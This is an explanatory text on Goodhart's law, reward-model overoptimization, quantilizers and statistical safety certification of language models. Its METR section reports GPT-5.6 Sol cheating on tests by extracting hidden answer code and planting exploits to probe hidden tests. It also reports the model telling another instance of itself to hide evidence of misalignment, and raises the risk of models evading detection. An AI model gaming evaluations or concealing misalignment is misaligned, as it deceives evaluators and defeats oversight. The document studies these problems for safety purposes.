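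The correlation between score and goal can fall even when selecting on the score still improves the goal. In the clinic's normal example, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.25 among the top one in 1,000, because the top scores are nearly equal and their differences explain little of the variation in the goal. An extra point of score still means half a point more of goal on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign: the correlation vanishes, but the goal still goes to its maximum. They call Goodhart's law weak if the expected goal stays below its maximum and strong if it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any negative correlation among top candidates, so the power-law example is strong by their definition but only weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's later one.

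El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that designers keep at least a fraction sqrt(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation. That is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a cautious heuristic for heavy tails. In the power-law example the correlation is 0.96, so a designer following the rule would keep at least the top 30%, though the expected goal peaks near the top 8%. In the normal example the rule would allow no selection, and the clinic would lose the 2.3 points.

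A pass rate can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it can't exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. For a real grader, the theorems therefore indicate which way the goal will move under strong selection, but the limits they describe may not be reachable.

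### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selecting on the score can't do worse on average than picking at random, because doing better on the goal never makes a candidate less likely to pass the threshold. Real discrepancies often depend on the goal. For example, a grader may be accurate on plain answers and erratic on evasive ones.

For jointly normal variables, dependence changes the amounts but usually not the direction. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the goal's share of a high score is

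(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive share. Without this assumption the share can be negative. For example, it is −1/4 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter-point loss in the goal. But a + c is also the covariance of score and goal over all candidates, so an audit of randomly chosen models could reveal the problem before any selection. In the jointly normal case, a measure positively correlated with the goal remains useful however hard one selects on it.

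This reassurance doesn't extend to thin tails in general, as a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues shows. The goal is standard normal. The discrepancy is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is unbiased at every level of the goal, and over all candidates it is positively correlated with the goal. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from candidates with a goal between −1 and 1, because a discrepancy of 6 is far more common than a goal of 6. Kwa and colleagues say the expected goal approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the candidates in this range with a goal near 1 need the smallest discrepancy to reach the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. Their conclusion still holds, since the expected goal stays bounded, and about 16% of unselected candidates have a goal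 above 1.

When the discrepancy has a heavy tail, its dependence on the goal can make selection harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a discrepancy that is more likely to be large when the goal is low. Overall, it follows a power law and exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger b here means a thinner tail. Above a high threshold m, the expected goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), compared with 1 for all candidates. They stress that a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster, which holds at a fixed threshold. But (η/m)^(b−1) is also approximately the fraction of candidates that pass, so a designer who keeps the top one in 10,000 gets an expected goal of about 0.0001 whatever the tail. For b above 3, choosing a small η can also bring the correlation between score and goal over all candidates arbitrarily close to 1, so a high correlation in an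 audit of random candidates would not rule out this outcome.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system in which such dependence could arise. A user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen, and the designers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a simulated user whose taste drifts too little. Score and goal correlate at 0.8 across versions. The highest goal value of any version is 56,539, but the version with the highest score has a goal value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that this simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how a test can miss a change that the algorithm itself causes after deployment.

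### An argument for limiting optimization

Maier and colleagues use the theorems to argue that developers should limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They consider a mismatch between the training objective and the developer's intent inevitable. If this discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, strong optimization eventually reaches a point where raising the score further does harm. They consider such a discrepancy a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because it can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves out. Nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because nobody can write the goal as a formula. Maier and colleagues therefore want developers to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to restrict the model's capacity. They add that optimization favours resistance to correction in systems that act autonomously, so the damage could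 be irreversible.

The normal example has no turning point. If the clinic had stopped at 100 candidates, the winner's soundness would have been 1.8 instead of 2.3, and the limit would have prevented no harm.

Selection can avoid the harmful regime even when the discrepancy does not have a thinner tail than the goal. The two tails are equal in the normal example, and the theorem by Kwa and colleagues even allows the goal to have the thinner tail, as long as the goal has no upper limit and the discrepancy is independent of it and has a tail thinner than any exponential. Maier and colleagues write that the discrepancy must have the thinner tail, which is too strict, though they acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

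Designers can also learn something about the tails, because they can observe the score. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. If the sum of goal and discrepancy has a thin tail, each part probably has one too, unless their extremes cancel. But Kwa and colleagues think that real errors do depend on the goal, and then thin tails are not enough. (Policies trained on a reward model raise further questions, because training changes which texts the model produces.)

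The argument of Maier and colleagues is strongest when dependence is likely and designers can observe the goal only after deployment, as in the recommendation example. Even then, it doesn't establish where a developer should stop, because a developer who can't locate the turning point can't tell how large a safety margin needs to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar limitation. It proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that some proxy with little of this information would still lead a sufficiently constrained agent to perform better than the present level. The second result suggests that moderate optimization can be useful, but it doesn't identify the right constraint for a given proxy.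 If a developer can measure the goal on selected candidates, even at great expense, it is more practical to watch for the point where the goal stops rising.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's (2026) test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a score can depend on what counts as success. In June, METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

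The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

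METR's standard method counts detected cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

All three figures come from the same model and the same set of attempts. Counting a cheat as a failure or as a success is a choice between two losses, and a generalization bound could cover the failure rate under either. Discarding the cheats changes the population, because the result then applies only to attempts without detected cheating. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. More data would make each estimate more precise, but the right rule depends on what the designer wants to know. Someone who needs working software that follows the rules should count a cheat as a failure, while someone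 worried about hacking may regard a successful exploit as a sign of ability.

METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.

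METR has since published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

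Even the strict scoring rule is a proxy, because it penalizes only the cheating that METR detects. A low rate of detected cheating can mean that a model rarely cheats or that it hides its cheating well, so selecting for a low rate favours both. METR finds some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

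## From a reward model's error to a policy's behaviour

The clinic's 1,000 candidate models were finished before it scored them, so scoring could not change their answers, but training a policy against a reward model does change the policy's answers. The clinic first fits the reward model to answers from its current policy, called the base policy, and bounds the reward model's average error on fresh answers from that policy. It then trains a second policy to get high scores from the reward model. The bound does not cover the second policy's answers, which differ from the base policy's.

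### The regret inequality

Let r(x, y) be the true reward of answer y to question x, here the physicians' rating from 0 to 1, and let r̂(x, y) be the reward model's score. With π₀ as the base policy, the reward model's average error is

ε = E_π₀[ |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)| ]

Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) for its average score. Among the policies that training could produce, let π\* have the highest true reward and π̂ the highest score. The regret of π̂ is the true reward that the clinic loses by optimizing the score:

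J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy scores higher than π̂. The other two are at most the average errors under π\* and π̂, so

regret ≤ E_π\*[ |r̂ − r| ] + E_π̂[ |r̂ − r| ]

Neither term is ε, which averages over the base policy's answers. But suppose neither policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the base policy does. Each answer's error then counts at most C times as much as it does in ε, and

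regret ≤ 2Cε

The number C is the coverage factor. To see why the inequality needs it, suppose the base policy gives one dangerous answer to a question with probability 0.001. The answer's true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. All other answers get correct scores below 1. The dangerous answer adds only 0.001 to the average error under the base policy. A policy trained without a limit on C will always give that answer because it has the highest score, so the average error rises to 1. If the clinic had kept C at 10 or below, the dangerous answer could have made up at most 1% of the output.

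A cap on the likelihood ratio is sufficient but not always necessary. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a weaker coefficient that compares the squared reward error under the target policy with the error under the policy that generated the data. If a reward model errs only on very long answers, a new policy can write short answers that the base policy never would without increasing the error. C is infinite in this case, but the coefficient can be small. The paper treats an ideal language model, rather than a reward, as the truth. It assumes that people tend to prefer whichever answer this model makes more probable, and proves that training on enough comparisons recovers the model.

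The inequality also requires an error measured in units of reward, which a bound on preference error, such as Liu and colleagues', does not provide. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that the usual training on comparisons captures which answer people prefer but not by how much. The difference between score and true reward can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the training loss is at its minimum.

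### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The base policy writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return a given answer only if it is among the n draws. The probability of that is at most n times the answer's probability in a single draw, so C is at most n.

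With an average error of 0.01 and n = 16, the inequality limits the regret to 0.32. Comparing the system with physicians who pick the best of the same 16 answers gives a limit half as large. If both pick the same answer, there is no regret. If they pick different ones, the regret is at most the sum of the reward model's errors on those two answers, and therefore at most the sum of its errors on all 16, which averages 0.16. At n = 100 this limit is 1, which is vacuous.

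The worst case is close to the limit when n is small. Suppose 1% of the base policy's answers are dangerous and get the top score, while the rest are nearly perfect and get correct scores. The system returns a dangerous answer whenever at least one of the n draws is dangerous. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100.

### Limiting a harm that nobody measured

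To calculate 2Cε, someone must first find ε by measuring the true reward on the base policy's answers. A cap on C is useful even without that measurement, as Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

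Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's answers by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. Answers in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the others disappear. For any harm c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base policy

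This holds even if nobody can define or recognize the harm. If the base policy causes an expected harm of 0.0001 per answer and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes an expected harm of at most 0.01 per answer. It reaches this limit if all the harmful answers are in the top 1%.

The price is a lower score. If the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the trade-off is:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base policy's | Expected harm, at most |
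|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.1 |

Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% multiplies the permitted harm by ten but adds only 0.7 standard deviations to the average score. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts Taylor's proof that no policy with the same limit on the likelihood ratio has a higher average score than a quantilizer. The average is highest when the policy raises the ratio to the limit for the highest-scoring answers and drops the rest. Best-of-100 sampling, whose ratio can also approach 100, averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, less than sampling from the top 1%.

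The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so for a harm measured from 0 to 1, it rules nothing out once the base policy's expected harm reaches q. It also applies only to the unit the quantilizer selects, such as a single action or a whole sequence. An agent that chooses from the top half of its options at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under the base policy.

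### What a divergence penalty allows

In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy instead of capping the likelihood ratio. They look for the policy that maximizes

E_π[ r̂(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small divergence still allows a large ratio. Raising the dangerous answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 is a hundredfold increase, but costs only 0.37 nats if the other answers shrink in proportion.

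The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With scores between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than exp(1/λ) times as likely. This limit is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. If every answer except the dangerous one has a score and a true reward of 0.5, the dangerous answer makes up 0.27% of the output at λ = 0.5, 13% at λ = 0.1 and 96% at λ = 0.05.

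Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They compare a policy trained on the gold reward, which perfectly captures a user's preferences, with one trained on a proxy at the same λ. The loss in gold reward depends on the exponential of the reward model's error divided by λ, so weakening the penalty can greatly magnify an error. If both rewards are bounded, the loss is at most the product of the root-mean-square error under the base policy, the standard deviation of the gold reward, and a constant that depends on λ. As in the regret inequality, the reward model's error is multiplied by a factor for the policy-training step.

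They also show that averaging n reward models reduces the loss to zero at a rate of 1/√n if the models' errors cancel on average. They acknowledge that this result doesn't cover systematic bias. If the clinic trained all its reward models on labels from physicians who overlook the same drug interaction, averaging the models would not correct the error.

### Measured overoptimization

These inequalities limit the damage but don't predict when it will occur. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement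 learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold score, measured from its initial value:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.

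A divergence penalty did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. They attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors could not explain the fall, because they produce no turning point.

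The true reward in this experiment is another learned model. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of this design is that it does not capture the difference between the labels and what people intend.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve for reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and finds that the same formula fits them with half the error of a quadratic curve.

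Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a new question with probability p. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, they prove that

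gain in true reward ≤ σ · sqrt( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The policy has no basis in the data for preferring any other answer, so at most it can pick the best of these. For σ = 1 and p = 0.01, increasing M from 100,000 to a million raises this limit only from 3.90 to 4.45.

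Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score at each M fits a straight line in √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. A line in ln M fits almost as well, at 0.990, while a line in √M reaches only 0.803. These fits are clear evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact square root, though statistical tests do favour it for the two larger proxies when the labels contain no noise. They used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer without a gold reward model could not do.

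Their theory explains a limit on true reward but not the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the data, and under the theory's assumptions, every policy's average score on this proxy equals its average true reward. Further optimization against the proxy may therefore fail to raise the average true reward, but it doesn't lower it. True reward can decline only if the reward model overrates some answers, as real ones do.

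Monteiro Paes and colleagues claim to have disproved the square-root relation between gain and divergence. They prove that when the policy exactly maximizes the penalized objective, its gain in the reward it was trained on is

λ · [ KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π) ]

This identity is correct, but the gain can still grow as the square root of the KL divergence. If the reward is normal under the base policy with variance σ², both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ²/λ, which equals σ · sqrt(2 · KL). Other reward distributions give different relationships between gain and KL.

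In experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the highest reward possible at each divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell far short. The main comparison scores each policy with the reward model it was optimized against, so it measures how efficiently each method raises that model's score, not the true reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n, but it peaked at a higher gold score.

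### Learning to compare candidates

All of these methods learn a reward function first and then optimize it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that this two-step approach can fail even when the labels are perfect. In the paper's setting, the true reward is an unknown function, from a known class, that labels each answer as good or bad. For each training question, the learner sees several answers drawn from the base policy, all correctly labelled.

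In one example from Hanneke and colleagues, the possible answers to each question are numbered, and all answers up to some cutoff are good. The cutoff varies between questions without any pattern. The base policy produces only the last good answer and the first bad one, each half the time. Choosing the lower number always works if both appear among the candidates. But a good-or-bad reward function learned in advance can't reliably tell the two apart on a new question, because the cutoffs for old questions don't help predict the new one. A numerical score that falls as the answer's number rises would solve this example, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether such scores are enough in general.

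Their own method learns to compare two answers to the same question. At test time, it compares every pair among k candidates and returns the answer with the most wins. Suppose G candidates are good and B are bad, with G at least 1, and every comparison between a good and a bad answer is correct. Each good answer then wins at least B times. A bad answer can only beat other bad ones, so it wins at most B − 1 times, and the winner must be good.

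If the base policy gives a good answer at least half the time, guaranteeing one 99% of the time requires k to be at least 11. With k = 11 there are 55 pairs, and the comparator's probability of misjudging a randomly drawn pair must be at most 1 in 11,000. A generalization bound can certify this error rate directly, because the pairs at test time come from the same base policy as those in training. The clinic accounts for the selection through the number of pairs instead of through C.

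The guarantee assumes that the labels are the true reward. Hanneke and colleagues note that their setting matches training on a verifier's verdicts. If unit tests supply the labels, the method therefore guarantees answers that pass the tests.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A developer who doesn't know the true reward may still know roughly how far the proxy is from it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this knowledge to derive a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. They study agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward for each action. The vector η lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's total expected reward is the dot product of η and the reward vector R.

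The possible vectors η form a solid with flat faces. At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. When it reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward.

Let φ be the angle between the proxy reward vector R and the current direction of training, counting only the part of each reward vector that can affect how policies compare. The proxy reward then rises by |R| · cos φ per unit of distance. Suppose the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors is at most θ. Moving in the current direction can lower the true reward only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which means that cos φ is less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy reward's rise per unit of distance falls below |R| · sin θ. For θ = 30 degrees, this threshold is half the steepest possible rise.

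Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated state spaces, where they had generated the true reward themselves. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule and the correct θ, it never fell. But the rule stops as soon as any reward function within the angle θ could begin to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

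If θ is larger than necessary, the only harm is that training stops too early. If θ is too small, the policy may in the worst case lose as much true reward as one trained without the stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how the proxy was learned, or from a costly evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

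## Certifying the property by measuring it

A developer can use expert judgement in a generalization bound as well as to decide when to stop training. If physicians can judge the clinic's answers, their verdicts can replace the automatic grader's marks in the bound. Physicians are slow and expensive, so it matters how much the bound can certify with a few thousand verdicts.

### A safety test on held-out data

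Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed in 2019 a class of learning algorithms that may refuse to return a model. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines undesirable behaviour with a function g, which is positive for an unacceptable model, and chooses a tolerated failure probability δ. An algorithm a that learns from random data D must then satisfy

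Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user doesn't have to know the value of g for any model. It is enough to supply a statistic that the algorithm can compute on a sample and whose expected value is g. If the clinic tolerates unsound answers to at most 5% of questions, the statistic is the share of unsound answers in the sample minus 0.05. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It splits the questions into two parts.
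2. On one part, it looks for a candidate model that does well on the main objective, such as patients' ratings, and seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. On the other part, it computes an upper confidence limit on the candidate's g, here from the physicians' marks.
4. It returns the candidate if the limit is at most zero, and otherwise reports "no solution found".

The candidate is fixed before the test begins, so the bound for a single model applies, and it doesn't depend on the description length. With 2,000 marked answers and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points. A candidate with 2% unsound answers in the test has an upper limit of 4.7% and passes. A candidate with 3% has an upper limit of 5.7% and fails, so the clinic gets no model.

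Student's t-test would give upper limits of about 2.5% and 3.6%, so both candidates would pass. But it assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the same idea, favours them because strict algorithms tend to need too much data. For pass-or-fail marks, the clinic can use an exact binomial calculation, which needs no approximation and gives nearly the same limits from the same data, 2.6% and 3.7%.

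Thomas and colleagues tested the approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian variants kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability.

They also simulated a person with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. In 200 trials it never returned a rule that violated the constraint. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar.

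The guarantee limits the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, but not the share of returned models that are unacceptable, because a refusal to return a model counts as a success. Suppose all the clinic's candidates give unsound answers to slightly more than 5% of questions, and the test wrongly passes one in twenty of them. Then every model that passes is unacceptable. If the clinic keeps submitting such candidates, each with fresh test data, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. To limit this chance, the clinic has to divide δ among the attempts.

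Thomas and colleagues also exclude undesirable behaviour that the user never considered, a limitation that sampling whole requirements is meant to reduce.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian scheme to language models. They train a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. They then train the policy to maximize the reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint that its average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation not exceed a threshold τ. The algorithm returns the trained policy only if it passes a t-test on the cost scores of its answers to held-out prompts. They applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with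 high probability.

The test scores the new policy's own answers, so it needs no coverage factor to carry a result over from the base policy. But "safe" here means that the cost model's average score is at most τ. The cost model is a proxy, and it may be less accurate on the new policy's answers than on the answers it was trained on.

Learning from comparisons also leaves the zero point of the cost undetermined. The modelled probability that people find one answer more harmful than another depends only on the difference between the two answers' costs. Adding 5 to every cost would not change how well they fit the comparisons, but it could turn a pass into a failure. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added loss terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, which gives the zero point some meaning. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. Averaging causes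 a further problem because costs can be negative, which lets many very harmless answers offset a few dangerous ones.

A clinic could avoid these problems by keeping the training procedure and replacing the cost scores in the final test with physicians' marks. The guarantee would then apply to the share of answers that physicians consider unsound.

### Requirements during training

The Seldonian guarantee allows an algorithm that always refuses. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, ask when a learner can meet its requirements and also perform well. They look for the model h in a class H that minimizes an average loss ℓ₀ while keeping other average losses ℓᵢ at or below limits cᵢ. Let P\* be the lowest value of the main loss that any model in the class can achieve within these limits. The class is learnable in their sense if, for any ε and δ,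 enough data make it possible to find a model that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[ℓ₀(h)] ≤ P\* + ε and E[ℓᵢ(h)] ≤ cᵢ + ε for every i

They also allow requirements that should hold for every example. The learned model may then violate such a requirement on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses pointwise constraints like these to fine-tune language models.

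Developers more often add a penalty for violations to the training loss. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that a generalization guarantee for the penalized loss does not guarantee that the model meets the requirement. Suppose the clinic minimizes the share of dissatisfied patients plus twice the share of unsound answers, and a bound limits this sum to 0.30. The share of unsound answers could still be between zero and 15%.

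Chamon and Ribeiro prove that the number of examples needed is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns of labels the class can produce. Ordinary learning needs data at the same rate, so they conclude that requirements do not make learning statistically harder.

The rule in their theorem is to choose the model with the lowest main loss among those that meet the limits on the sample. As stated, this rule can fail. Suppose the clinic has two models, and the one patients prefer gives unsound answers to exactly 5% of questions, which is the limit. In about half of all samples, however large, its measured rate will be above 5%, and following the rule will give the clinic the other model, which may be far worse. Raising the limit on the sample by ε/2 solves the problem, and the conclusion about data requirements still holds.

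For large neural networks, even finding a model that meets the limits on the sample can be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore give each requirement a weight in the training objective and raise it while the model violates that requirement. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses this kind of method to train a language model for high reward while keeping a score for unwanted behavior below a threshold. It bounds how far the result can fall short of the best reward and how far it can exceed the threshold.

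The sample-size formula is of little use for certifying a language model, because d is typically about as large as the number of parameters, or larger. A clinic can train with constraints and then rely on a held-out test, whose margin of error doesn't depend on d.

### Choosing how often to defer

The clinic can decide when to use its model instead of retraining it. Suppose the model answers a question if its confidence is at least λ, and a nurse answers otherwise. The loss is 1 if the model gives an unsound answer and 0 otherwise. A higher λ reduces this loss but gives the nurse more work.

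Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of λ as a series of hypothesis tests. For each of 20 possible thresholds, the clinic starts from the hypothesis that the true risk R(λ) exceeds the tolerated level α, here 5%. It then computes a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few unsound answers if that hypothesis is true. The procedure returns every threshold with a p-value of at most δ/20, or 0.0025. This is the union bound again, with equal shares. The guarantee is

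Pr( R(λ) ≤ α for every returned λ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With 2,000 marked questions, a threshold at which the model gave 60 unsound answers has a p-value of about 0.00002 and passes. One at which it gave 80 has a p-value of about 0.055 and fails.

The clinic can avoid dividing δ by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It starts with the threshold that refers the most questions to the nurse, tests each threshold in turn at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first one that fails. It can then choose any threshold that passed, even using the same data to decide. The procedure also works if the risk does not fall steadily as λ rises, and it can control several risks at once.

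*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses hypothesis testing to check whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit when most of the labels come from an imperfect automatic judge. A small set of gold labels provides estimates of how often the judge flags real failures (TPR) and how often it flags acceptable answers (FPR). The test then replaces the limit α with

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

which is the correction formula for verifier errors, solved for the judge's rate. If the judge flags 60% of unsound answers and 1% of sound ones, a limit of 5% on unsound answers becomes a limit of 3.95% on flagged answers. The test also has to allow for errors in the two estimated rates, which can be large. If 35 of 1,000 gold labels are failures, the estimate of 60% rests on 35 answers and has a standard error of about 8 points.

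Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and allows a less cautious threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that no example's loss ever rises when λ does. For losses between 0 and 1, they choose the smallest λ for which

( total loss on the n examples + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

and prove that the expected loss on the next example is at most α:

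E[ L_{n+1}(λ̂) ] ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the largest loss the next example could have. To see why this is enough, suppose the clinic already had the next example and chose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. If the examples are equally likely to arrive in any order, the new one is a random draw from the n + 1, so its expected loss at this λ is at most α. The λ the clinic actually chooses is at least as high, and a higher λ never raises the loss.

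The procedures differ in how many of the 2,000 marked questions may have unsound model answers when the limit is 5%:

| Procedure | Unsound answers allowed | The limit then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test of one model, Hoeffding's inequality | 45 | With 95% confidence |
| Held-out test of one model, exact binomial calculation | 83 | With 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test, 20 thresholds with equal shares | 70 | With 95% confidence |
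| Learn then Test, thresholds in a fixed order | 79 | With 95% confidence |
| Conformal risk control | 99 | On average over repeated calibrations |

If the clinic can adjust the threshold finely, conformal risk control leaves the true rate slightly above 5% in roughly half of all calibrations. That may be acceptable for a company that calibrates hundreds of systems, but a clinic that calibrates once will probably prefer a statement about its own threshold.

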